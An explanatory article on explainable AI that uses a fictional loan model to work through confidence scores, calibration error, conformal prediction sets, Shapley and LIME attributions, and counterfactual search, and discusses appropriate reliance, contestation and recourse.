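# Confidence scores and counterfactual explanations as tools for checking and challenging model predictions

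## Judging, contesting and changing a model's decision

A computer system can show confidence scores and counterfactual explanations alongside its predictions. A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its prediction is correct. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another result. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models (programs that learn to predict from past cases) understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their results. Such models now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. Confidence scores and counterfactual explanations are supposed to help people catch the model's mistakes and help those who get a bad result do something about it.

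### One refused loan

Suppose a bank predicts repayment with a very small model. The model takes three facts about an applicant: yearly income in thousands of dollars, the debt ratio (the percentage of income that goes to paying debts) and the number of years in the current job. It combines them into a score, z:

z = 0.5 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt ratio + 0.20 × years in the job

The chance of repayment is then 1/(1 + e^−z), which is 50% when z is zero and rises towards 100% as z grows. The bank lends if the chance is at least 50%.

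An applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 35 and 2 years in the job. This gives z = 0.5 + 2.0 − 3.5 + 0.4 = −0.6, which corresponds to a 35% chance of repayment, and the bank refuses the application. The model therefore predicts with 65% confidence that this person will not repay. These numbers are fictional, and real credit models have many more inputs.

The applicant, or a loan officer at the bank, might see any of four displays:

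| Display | On the screen | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Will not repay: 65% | How likely is this prediction to be right? |
| Key decision indicators | Debt ratio (−3.5), income (+2.0), years in the job (+0.4) | Why this prediction? |
| Alternatives | Will repay: 35% | What else might be true? |
| Counterfactual explanation | With a debt ratio of 29 instead of 35, the bank would have lent | What would have had to be different? |

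Users ask questions close to these. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of user questions from earlier research and interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. They match a list of contributing inputs to "why" and a counterfactual to "how to be that", meaning what has to change to get a different prediction. An older list by Lim and Dey, who studied devices that react to their surroundings, includes questions about confidence and alternatives, which they called "certainty" and "what else".

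The 65% confidence score is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 65 of every 100 predictions with that score are correct. The indicators in the table are based on the size of each term in the formula, which is the crudest of several ways to calculate them. When a model has two possible answers, there is only one alternative to display, and its probability is 100% minus the confidence score. Displaying alternatives is much more useful to a doctor considering five candidate diagnoses.

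The counterfactual in the table is one of several true ones. The applicant was 0.6 short, and a debt ratio of 29, an income of 52, or 5 years in the job would each have closed the gap. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. By their definition, a counterfactual keeps every other variable constant and describes only the model. It need not match cause and effect in the world, so it can be true even when the model is wrong about the applicant.

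### Two readers of the same screen

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, list five groups who want explanations: developers, business owners, regulators, decision-makers and the people whom the model affects. The loan officer is a decision-maker, who uses the model's prediction to decide a case, and the applicant is a person the model affects. They differ more in power than in knowledge. An officer who thinks the 35% is too low can override the model and lend, while an applicant who thinks so, perhaps with better reasons, can only ask the bank to reconsider, or reapply after changing something.

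Their interests also differ. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) gives the example of a lender who worries that applicants will game a system they understand too well. Applicants need not contest a decision alone. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) counts lawyers, judges and activists among those who may want to challenge a model's output.

Some loan decisions involve no loan officer. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, assume full automation for simplicity, because when a person has the final say, the applicant also has to find out how that person interpreted the prediction. A loan officer can make a bad decision by misusing a sound prediction, or use good judgment to make up for a poor prediction.

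### Three things to do with a prediction

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for explanations given to people affected by a decision: helping them understand it, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change to get a better result next time. Understanding a refusal does not by itself get an applicant a loan. A more demanding version of the first aim is to judge whether the prediction is right, which the loan officer also needs to do.

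A model's decision can be right in two senses. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call a decision normatively correct if it fits the fact the bank cares about, so that people who would repay get the loan and people who would not are refused. They call it epistemically correct if it fits the true probability of repayment for people with those features, measured against the bank's threshold. Suppose exactly 35 of every 100 people with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 35 and 2 years in the job would repay, and that this is below the bank's threshold. Refusing all 100 is then epistemically correct every time and normatively wrong 35 times. The bank would need more information to tell those 35 from the other 65, because all 100 have the same three inputs.

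Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong to get the bank to review or reverse it. European data-protection law gives people a right to do this with some automated decisions. Suppose the bank's file is out of date and the applicant's debt ratio is really 28. Then z is 0.1, the chance of repayment is 52%, and the bank should have lent by its own rule. Huang and Grote, who discuss a similar mortgage refusal, distinguish between the evidence needed to trigger a review and the evidence needed to overturn the decision. Proof of the correct debt ratio should be enough for both. Evidence that the model's prediction for this applicant was very uncertain is weaker and hardly counts as an explanation, but they think it can still help the applicant's case.

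Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision in future. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, whereas one who contests it suspects that it is wrong. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes a cooperative relationship and contestation an adversarial one, since a bank may not want people to find its mistakes. Confusing the two can do harm, since advice to pay off debts doesn't help someone whose debts the bank recorded wrongly.

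Knowing which profile would get the loan also doesn't guarantee that the applicant can reach it. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguish the profile that would have led to the loan from the actions that would have led to that profile. In the example, an income of 52 is enough if everything else stays constant. But if the applicant gets the higher salary by changing employers, the years in the job drop to zero, z comes to −0.4, and the bank refuses again, at 40%. Advice is actionable only if the particular person can carry it out. Staying in the job until year five would work if income and debts hold steady, but it means three years without the loan, and the applicant may have no way to get it sooner even with a complete understanding of the decision.

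### Relying on a model and trusting it

For a decision-maker, judging predictions well goes by the name of appropriate reliance: following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. When the model predicts that an applicant will not repay, the cases look like this:

| Would the applicant have repaid? | Officer refuses | Officer lends |
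|---|---|---|
| No (the model is right) | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Yes (the model is wrong) | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A single case is weak evidence of good judgment, because an officer who lends to everybody will sometimes land in the bottom right corner of the table without having judged anything. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which count cases in roughly the way the table does. Ten others record what the person thought before seeing the model's answer and concentrate on the cases where the two differed. Schemmer and colleagues argue for this stricter count. An officer who already meant to refuse, and then sees a matching prediction, makes the same decision as one who weighed the prediction and accepted it, so the table counts both in the same way.

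People's trust in a model, which is an attitude, and their reliance on it, which is behaviour, can both rise without their judgment improving. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an officer follows it 70% of the time regardless of whether it is right. The officer makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by following the model and 6 by overriding it. If a more persuasive display raises the rate to 90% for right and wrong predictions alike, correct decisions rise to 74, but the officer now accepts 18 of the 20 wrong predictions instead of 14. Always following the model would give 80 correct decisions. To beat that, the officer has to tell right predictions from wrong ones. For example, following 90% of the right ones and only half of the wrong ones gives 82.

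*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not override wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and that difference could easily be chance. There was no sign that explanations moved people towards right advice more than towards wrong advice.

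*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who had a relevant fact that the AI lacked, and who knew that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning and in 81.3% when they saw a brief version of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised people's confidence in their answers but not their accuracy, which was 48.8% with explanations and 49.8% with the prediction alone. The experimenters had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

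People can also follow a model's advice even though they say they would be unlikely to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, they still adopted the chatbot's answer 61% of the time. The researchers put the average rate of switching by chance at 40%, so the chatbot still had some influence, but less than the 61% suggests. When the researchers then asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the students' average rating was 2.5 out of 7.

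Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) broadly welcomed explanations, and some linked them to higher trust, but the explanations did not measurably change how much of the advice they accepted. Eye tracking suggested that participants were reading the explanation instead of the shift plan they were meant to check. A survey in which users praise a display or report more trust is therefore poor evidence that they would catch a bad prediction.

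### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theory is most useful for showing what cannot work. If a proof shows that even an ideally informed applicant could not detect an error from a particular display, then an ordinary applicant could not either. A proof that a display could help is less useful, because someone still has to find out how often its assumptions hold and what people do with the display.

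Controlled experiments can separate over-reliance from under-reliance, because the researchers know the right answer to every case and can randomly assign participants to displays. But the experiments are often unrealistic. For example, a crowd worker playing a loan officer loses nothing by approving a bad loan. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI.

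Researchers can test a counterfactual method on the records of thousands of applicants and check, for example, how many of its counterfactuals call for an impossible change, such as getting younger. This is a good way to expose useless advice in bulk, but no applicant reads the advice or tries to follow it. Studies with people are also rare in the wider field of explainable AI. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers by keyword, of which only 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people.

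Statutes and court rulings establish what a bank owes an applicant it has refused, and what a court ordered in a particular dispute. They are a poor guide to how refused applicants usually fare because, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, most disputes over such decisions are unlikely to reach a court.

Observational studies in working banks and hospitals involve real stakes, which experiments lack, but they often have no comparison group. Lending studies also have missing data that are very hard to recover, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a loan officer accepts the model's mistaken refusals, the bank's repayment records will not show those mistakes.

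## What confidence scores and shortlists can promise in theory

The 65% confidence score on the refused loan can be taken at face value only if the bank's model is calibrated. Formally, calibration requires that for every score c

P(the prediction is right | the score is c) = c

Weather forecasts have to meet the same standard: it should rain on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that another calibrated forecast could put the chance of rain on one of those days at 30%. Both forecasts can be calibrated because they group the days differently. Two calibrated credit models can disagree about one applicant in the same way, which is called predictive multiplicity if the models are also equally accurate. Because a calibrated score describes all the cases that share it, an applicant can't use it to determine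 whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual frequency of right answers. Most models give too many different scores for anyone to check each one, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar scores. In the version that *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) sets out, they take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, multiply it by the bin's share of all cases, and add up the results. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented predictions:

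| Scores in the bin | Cases | Average score | Right | Gap (points) | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 400 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70–90% | 400 | 80% | 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 90–100% | 200 | 95% | 85% | 10 | 2 |

The expected calibration error is 4 percentage points, all of it from scores that are too high.

The true error in the first row may be larger than it looks. Suppose the model gave half of the 400 cases a score of 55% and got 65% of them right, and gave the other half a score of 65% and got 55% right. Every score in the bin would be off by 10 points, but the errors would cancel in the average. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can make the true error look smaller but never larger. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but each contains fewer cases, so chance alone produces gaps between scores and accuracy. *V-ECE* (2026) notes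 that this noise puts the usual estimate above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. An error of 4 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many bins and cases were used.

Gopalan and Hu give an example of a deeper fault in the measure, in which half of all applicants always repay and half never do. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of repayment has a calibration error of zero. A second model gives 50.1% to those who will repay and 49.9% to those who won't. Its error is 49.9 points, because everyone with a 50.1% chance repays and nobody with a 49.9% chance does. Yet the second model is far more useful, since its scores separate the two groups perfectly.

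### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can also be calibrated without helping the user choose between cases. If it gives every prediction a confidence score of 75% and is right on 75% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but a loan officer who wants to override its mistakes can't use the scores to find them.

That requires higher scores for right answers than for wrong ones. Statisticians call this discrimination (unrelated to unfair treatment of groups). They often measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that gives every case a score of 75% gets 50% on this measure, the same as random scores.

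Suppose a model is right on 90% of one half of cases (A) and 60% of the other half (B). A loan officer working alone is right on 70% of both. The officer's best plan is to follow the model only when it is more likely to be right than the officer is, which means when its confidence score exceeds 70%. The result depends on which scores the officer sees:

| Scores shown | Half A | Half B | Right overall |
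|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on A, 60% on B | Follows the model: 90% | Decides alone: 70% | 80% |
| 75% on everything | Follows the model: 90% | Follows the model: 60% | 75% |
| 60% on A, 90% on B | Decides alone: 70% | Follows the model: 60% | 65% |

The predictions are the same in all three rows. With good scores, the officer does better than the 75% that comes from always following the model. When the two scores are swapped, the same rule does worse than ignoring the model. The discrimination measure is 70% in the first row and 30% in the last. The swap leaves the average score and the overall accuracy at 75%, so someone who compared only those would miss it, but the expected calibration error rises to 30 points.

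Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a bank may lose more from some than from others. If a bad loan costs nine times as much as turning away a good customer, the bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is at least 90%. The main promise of calibration is that a bank with different costs can use the same model with a different cut-off. Gopalan and Hu show that, whatever the payoffs, a user who treats calibrated scores as true probabilities does at least as well as with any other rule based on the scores alone. If the scores are somewhat off and payoffs range from 0 to 1, the average loss from trusting them is at most twice the expected calibration error, so an error of 4 percentage points (measured without bins) lowers the average payoff by at most 0.08.

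The promise covers only users who rely on the scores alone. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), Hullman, Wu and colleagues observe that if a person has no relevant information beyond the model's, full automation should give the best decisions, and the only reasons left to keep the person are ones like legal liability. Organisations usually keep a loan officer or doctor because that person may have information the model lacks. In that case, the scores are calibrated to the model's information and may be wrong given everything the person knows.

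### When the user has private information

An obvious way to combine two judgments is to go with whoever is more confident. This can fail even if both are calibrated. Suppose an officer and a model each attach 80% confidence to half of their predictions and 60% to the other half, over 100 cases:

- In 40 cases both have 80% confidence, agree, and are right.
- In 40 cases both have 60% confidence and agree, and they are right in 20.
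- In 20 cases they disagree, one with 80% confidence and the other with 60%. Each is the more confident one in 10 of these, and the less confident one is always right.

Both are calibrated, and each alone is right in 70 cases, but going with the more confident one is right in only 60. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party, unless it always defers to the same one. Even then, it can safely defer to another party who is completely certain. The 70% cut-off worked earlier because the example specified how often the officer was right in each half. Calibration doesn't supply that information, so someone has to learn it from past cases.

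Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study a user who forms a view, sees the model's confidence score, and then makes a yes-or-no decision. They call a decision rule rational if higher confidence, whether the user's or the model's, never makes a "yes" less likely. They prove that in some situations every rational rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence rises with how often "yes" is correct.

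The table below uses the layout of the smallest example in their proof, with invented repayment rates. Each filled cell stands for 100 applicants and shows how many repay. The model's scores here are chances of repayment.

| Officer's confidence in repayment | Model: 50% | Model: 60% | Model: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | – | – |
| Medium | 30 | 90 | – |
| High | 90 | 30 | 90 |

The model is calibrated. For example, 120 of the 200 applicants with a score of 60% repay. The officer's judgment is also sound, since repayment rises from 30% in the low group to 60% in the medium group and 70% in the high group. The best policy is to lend to the groups where 90 repay and refuse those where 30 do, which gives 480 right decisions out of 600. But at a model score of 60%, that means lending to applicants the officer rates medium and refusing those the officer rates high. A rational officer won't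 do that, and so can make at most 440 right decisions. That is still more than the officer alone (400) or the model alone (360), so the score helps, but less than it could.

The condition that rules out such cases is alignment between the user's confidence, h, and the model's, b. For any two pairs with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, it requires

P(repays | h, b) ≤ P(repays | h′, b′)

In the table, the pair (medium, 60%) has a repayment rate of 90% and the pair (high, 60%) only 30%, which breaks the condition. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if the condition holds everywhere, some rational rule is the best possible. If no pair is out of order by more than 4 points, some rational rule comes within 10 points of the best achievable accuracy.

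Hullman and colleagues use "rational" to describe an ideal user who knows how often each outcome occurs with each combination of signals. That user would read the table and make all 480 right decisions. The theorem is therefore best understood as a limit on what people can achieve by ordinary good sense, without a record of how their own judgments and the model's scores combine.

Alignment would also make such a record easier to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment the best rule is a cut-off on the model's score, with a separate cut-off for each level of the user's confidence. With three levels and 100 possible scores, an officer has to learn three cut-offs instead of 300 decisions. Over T cases, the total loss compared with knowing the best rule from the start can grow in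 proportion to √(300 × T) without alignment, but no faster than √(3 × T × log T) with it. The proof assumes that the user finds out the true outcome of every case, which a bank can't do for the people it refuses.

One way to get alignment is multicalibration, which calibrates the model within many groups as well as overall. It was designed to protect groups such as patients with an unusual medical history, whose scores can be badly off without much effect on the average. Here the groups are the levels of the officer's confidence. In the table, the 60% score would become 90% for the medium group and 30% for the high group. The officer would therefore have to give an opinion before seeing a score, and the system would need enough past cases at every confidence level. In a card game with 703 participants, people made better decisions when alignment was closer, according to *Human-Alignment Influences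 the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez.

### Building a prediction set

When there are more than two possible answers, a model can show a shortlist instead of a score. The simplest kind has a fixed length, such as the three likeliest diagnoses. A prediction set varies in length so as to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, and the usual way to build one is called conformal prediction. The common "split" version takes any trained model and a separate batch of calibration cases whose right answers are known. Suppose a hospital wants a rate of 90% and has nine such cases:

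1. For each calibration case, take the probability the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. This is the error score. If the model gave the right diagnosis only 20%, the error score is 0.80.
2. Sort the error scores and find the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of cases. With nine cases this is position 9, the largest score. Say it is 0.80.
3. For a new patient, keep every answer whose error score would be no more than 0.80, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

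Suppose the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the set contains the first two. If it gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that diagnosis, and if it gives four diagnoses 0.25 each, the set contains all four. Six diagnoses with equal probabilities would give an empty set, because each would have a probability of about 0.17.

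This works because the new error score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine earlier ones. The new score then has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest, so the right answer is in the set at least 90% of the time. With only eight earlier cases, step 2 would require a ninth score that doesn't exist, and the hospital would have to keep every answer.

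This argument holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated. A poor model produces longer sets, but a good model's sets can be much shorter than a fixed shortlist. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used a model that sorted photographs into 20 kinds of object. The model's three most likely answers included the right one 95.0% of the time, while conformal sets averaging 1.68 answers included it 94.1% of the time. Participants were also more accurate with the conformal sets.

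### An average guarantee

The 90% is an average over cases. For example, the sets could include the right diagnosis for 95% of 800 common patients and 70% of 200 unusual ones. The average is a poor guide to one person's chance, as the set of two diagnoses above shows. By the model's own probabilities, the chance that it includes the right answer is 0.45 + 0.30, or 75%.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions about the data. Some methods aim for this within chosen groups, but they need more calibration cases. Hullman and colleagues cite medical papers that nevertheless describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty.

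The average also runs over the possible batches of calibration cases, but a hospital has only one. With nine cases, there is a 13% chance (0.8 to the ninth power) that the cut-off will cover fewer than 80% of future patients. A larger batch makes this much less likely, but it doesn't help if the hospital starts to see a different mix of patients, because the new patients are then no longer comparable with the calibration cases.

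### Deciding with a prediction set

With a calibrated probability, a user can weigh each possible result by its probability and choose the action with the best average outcome. A prediction set doesn't support this calculation because it doesn't show which of its members is more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that its best use is therefore underdefined, even for a user with no private information.

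Suppose half of a doctor's patients have disease A, a third have B and a sixth have C. A 90% prediction set for a new patient contains only B and C. The harm from each possible action, in invented units, is:

| Action | If it is B | If it is C | If it is A (not in the set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for B | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Treat for C | 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Treat for C and test for A | 4 | 1 | 10 |

A doctor who uses the set to narrow the options and then picks the more common disease will treat for B. One who considers B and C equally likely and forgets about A will treat for C, with an average harm of 1.5 against 2.5 for each of the other actions. A third doctor might leave 10% for A and split the other 90% between B and C in proportion to how common they are, which gives 60% for B and 30% for C. Testing for A is then by far the best choice, with an average harm of 3.7 against more than 11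 for the others. Hullman and colleagues describe versions of all these strategies. Even the third, which looks the most careful, rests on a misunderstanding of how the method builds sets, since the 90% does not apply to each set separately.

Defenders of prediction sets can reply that the best use is well defined for a cautious user. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues consider someone who wants the best result they can count on with, say, 90% probability, and will give up some average benefit to get it. They prove that this user needs only a suitable prediction set and the rule of choosing the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. In the table, that action is treating for C, which has a worst harm of 3 within the set. On their account, calibrated probabilities suit people who care about averages, while prediction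 sets suit people who want a dependable minimum. But the set has to be chosen with the harms in mind, so the shortest set that reaches 90% may not be the right one.

Hullman and colleagues accept this result and think such caution may be reasonable in medicine, but not necessarily elsewhere. It also has a blind spot, since the rule ignores everything outside the set. Treating for C does 100 units of harm if the patient has A. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, give a rule that takes this into account. For a 90% set, the worst average harm of an action is

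worst harm inside the set + 0.1 × (worst harm outside − worst harm inside)

where the second term counts only if the harm outside is greater. Treating for C now comes to 3 + 0.1 × 97 = 12.7, and adding the test for A brings it down to 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.6. In their experiments, which included medical diagnosis, this rule led to fewer critical mistakes than the cautious one. Their proof assumes 90% coverage for every kind of patient, which is generally impossible to guarantee, so the evidence that it works with ordinary sets comes from those experiments. The doctor also has to put a number on the harm from every disease, including those the set leaves out.

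Another defence is that people may not use calibrated probabilities in the ideal way either. A list of several diagnoses might at least stop a doctor from settling on one too early. In an interview study that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. This is risky because the sets' guarantee holds only on average. In the example with four diagnoses, a doctor who ruled out the two missing from the set would be dismissing a 25% chance that one of them was correct, according to the model's probabilities.

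## How key decision indicators and counterfactuals are computed

When the indicators in the loan example are just the terms of the formula, income (+2.0) counts in the applicant's favour. But it would do so for anyone who earns anything, so a more useful method compares the applicant with somebody else. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and five years in the job. That person's score is 0.5 + 2.5 − 3.0 + 1.0 = 1.0, which is a 73% chance of repayment. The contribution of each feature (each input to the model) is its weight times the difference between the applicant and the average:

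- Income: 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5
- Debt ratio: −0.10 × (35 − 30) = −0.5
- Years in the job: 0.20 × (2 − 5) = −0.6

These add up to −1.6, the full difference between the average score of 1.0 and the applicant's −0.6. Short employment is now the top reason, and income counts against the applicant.

The bank could also have compared the applicant with a typical successful applicant. If the successful applicant has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 30 and three years in the job, the contributions are −1.0, −0.5 and −0.2, and income is the top reason. Both lists are correct, so a list of indicators means little to a reader who doesn't know which comparison produced it.

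### Shapley values and LIME

This calculation works because each feature in the formula has one fixed weight, which isn't true of many models. Suppose the bank subtracts another 1.0 from the score of anyone who has both a debt ratio above 32 and less than three years in the job. The applicant's score drops to −1.6, and no single weight determines how much of the extra deduction is due to the debts and how much to the short employment.

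Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the calculation goes like this:

1. Start with the average applicant.
2. Replace the features one at a time with the real applicant's values, and record how much the score changes at each step.
3. Do the same for every possible order of the features. Three features have six orders.
4. Average the changes for each feature.

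The extra deduction appears only once both the debt ratio and the years have changed, so it goes to whichever changes later. Each changes later in half of the orders, so each gets −0.5. The contributions are then −0.5 for income, −1.0 for the debt ratio and −1.1 for years in the job. With 20 features there are over a million combinations of replaced and unreplaced values, so programs such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually work from a sample or use shortcuts for particular types of model. Some combinations may describe impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the job.

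LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, replaces the model with a simple formula that is roughly right near one applicant:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's file with random changes.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results, and show the features with the largest weights.

The answer depends on what counts as close. If the copies change the debt ratio by less than 3 points and the length of employment by less than a year, every copy gets the extra deduction. The fitted formula then includes the deduction as a constant, and both features keep their ordinary weights. With bigger changes, some copies don't get the deduction, and both features get larger weights. Wachter and colleagues found that even in simple cases, such local formulas gave widely varying estimates of how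 important a variable was. They knew of no work on explaining these limits to lay people. In a later paper, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, the same three researchers (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter) accept that simplified models can teach trained professionals how a system behaves and where it might break.

### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual needs no simplified formula, because the search runs the model itself. In the method of Wachter and colleagues, a computer looks for the changed input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

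λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- **The loss**, (f(x′) − y′)², is the squared gap between the model's output for the changed applicant, f(x′), and the target, y′. For the loan, the target is a 50% chance of repayment.
- **The distance**, d(x, x′), measures how far the changed applicant is from the real one, x.
- **The weight**, λ, sets how much a missed target matters compared with a large change. If it is low, the best solution is to change almost nothing and miss the target. The computer therefore solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to the target.

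The search for a counterfactual uses the same kind of optimisation as neural network training, but it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights. It moves in small steps and can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random points and keep the best result.

The distance has to put thousands of dollars, percentage points and years on a common scale. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and add the results. For income, this deviation is the median of the gaps between each applicant's income and the median income. A change therefore counts as large if it is large compared with the ordinary differences between applicants.

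In the original loan example, without the extra deduction, an income of 52, a debt ratio of 29 or five years in the job would each reverse the refusal. Suppose the deviations are 15 for income, 5 for the debt ratio and 2 for years. The distances are 12/15, 6/5 and 3/2, so the method returns the income of 52. Other scales give other answers:

| Scale | Income of 52 | Debt ratio of 29 | Five years in the job | Nearest |
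|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations of 15, 5 and 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Income |
| Deviations of 6, 5 and 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Debt ratio |
| No scaling | 12 | 6 | 3 | Years in the job |

The second row could describe a bank whose applicants all earn similar amounts. The model and the applicant are the same in every row.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. For one student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, they searched for changes that would raise the prediction to the average. With unscaled distances, the search mostly changed the grade average, raising it to 4.4 and the exam score to 31.2. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, another measure of spread, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to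 33.0.

### Few changes and plausible values

The counterfactual also depends on how the distance combines the changes. Euclidean distance squares each change before adding, so several small changes add up to less than one large one. With the deviations from the first row, the applicant's counterfactual would be an income of 47, a debt ratio of 33.5 and two and a half years in the job. Adding the sizes of the changes without squaring them tends to give a sparse counterfactual, one that changes few features. Wachter and colleagues used this kind of distance with a model of diabetes risk. Of the three results they print, two change only the insulin level and one changes insulin and glucose. A counterfactual can target a score as well as a yes or no, and theirs targeted a risk score of 0.5.

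A search with no other limits can also return impossible values. In the law-school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first results included −0.65 and 2.02. The researchers then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again at 1, and kept the closer result. For the diabetes model, they limited every value to the range found in the training data. Limits on single features still allow unlikely combinations, such as the 22-year-old with 20 years in the job. One search method in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) addresses this by guiding the search with prototypes, which are typical cases that have the desired result. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen, 2026) changes the model instead, using counterfactuals during training so that the finished model's counterfactuals are plausible and actionable.

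A search for the smallest change that alters a prediction can go badly wrong with images. Changes that people can barely see can make an image classifier give a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues describe these changes, known as adversarial perturbations, as essentially counterfactuals by another name. The altered image is very close to the original but isn't quite like any real image, so it is useless as an explanation.

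Categories need different mathematics because no value lies between "employed" and "self-employed". Integer programming, which Russell applied to counterfactuals in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), gives each option a variable that must be 0 or 1, with exactly one set to 1. A solver then finds the nearest valid input that gets the loan. According to *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), such classical tools handle only certain mathematically convenient models, while searching by small steps requires a model whose output changes smoothly, and even then it can't guarantee the nearest result. That paper instead translates the model into logical formulas for a solver. Decision trees are also hard to search by small steps because their output changes in jumps. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, Lučić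 (2022) replaced the jumps with smooth approximations and found a counterfactual for every case in the data.

### Several counterfactuals at once

Any combination of values that brings z to at least zero is a true counterfactual for the refused applicant, so there are far more than three. An income of 46 with a debt ratio of 32 is one, and an income of 500 is another.

Whoever chooses the distance measure decides which counterfactual the applicant sees. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that counterfactuals and the lists of main reasons that US credit law requires both highlight some features and withhold others, and are more subjective than they look. Because a single counterfactual may name something the person can't change when another feature would have been easier to change, Wachter and colleagues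 suggest giving several.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built this into the search with a method called DiCE. It looks for a whole set of counterfactuals that makes the following total as small as possible, in the form that *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives:

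average loss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

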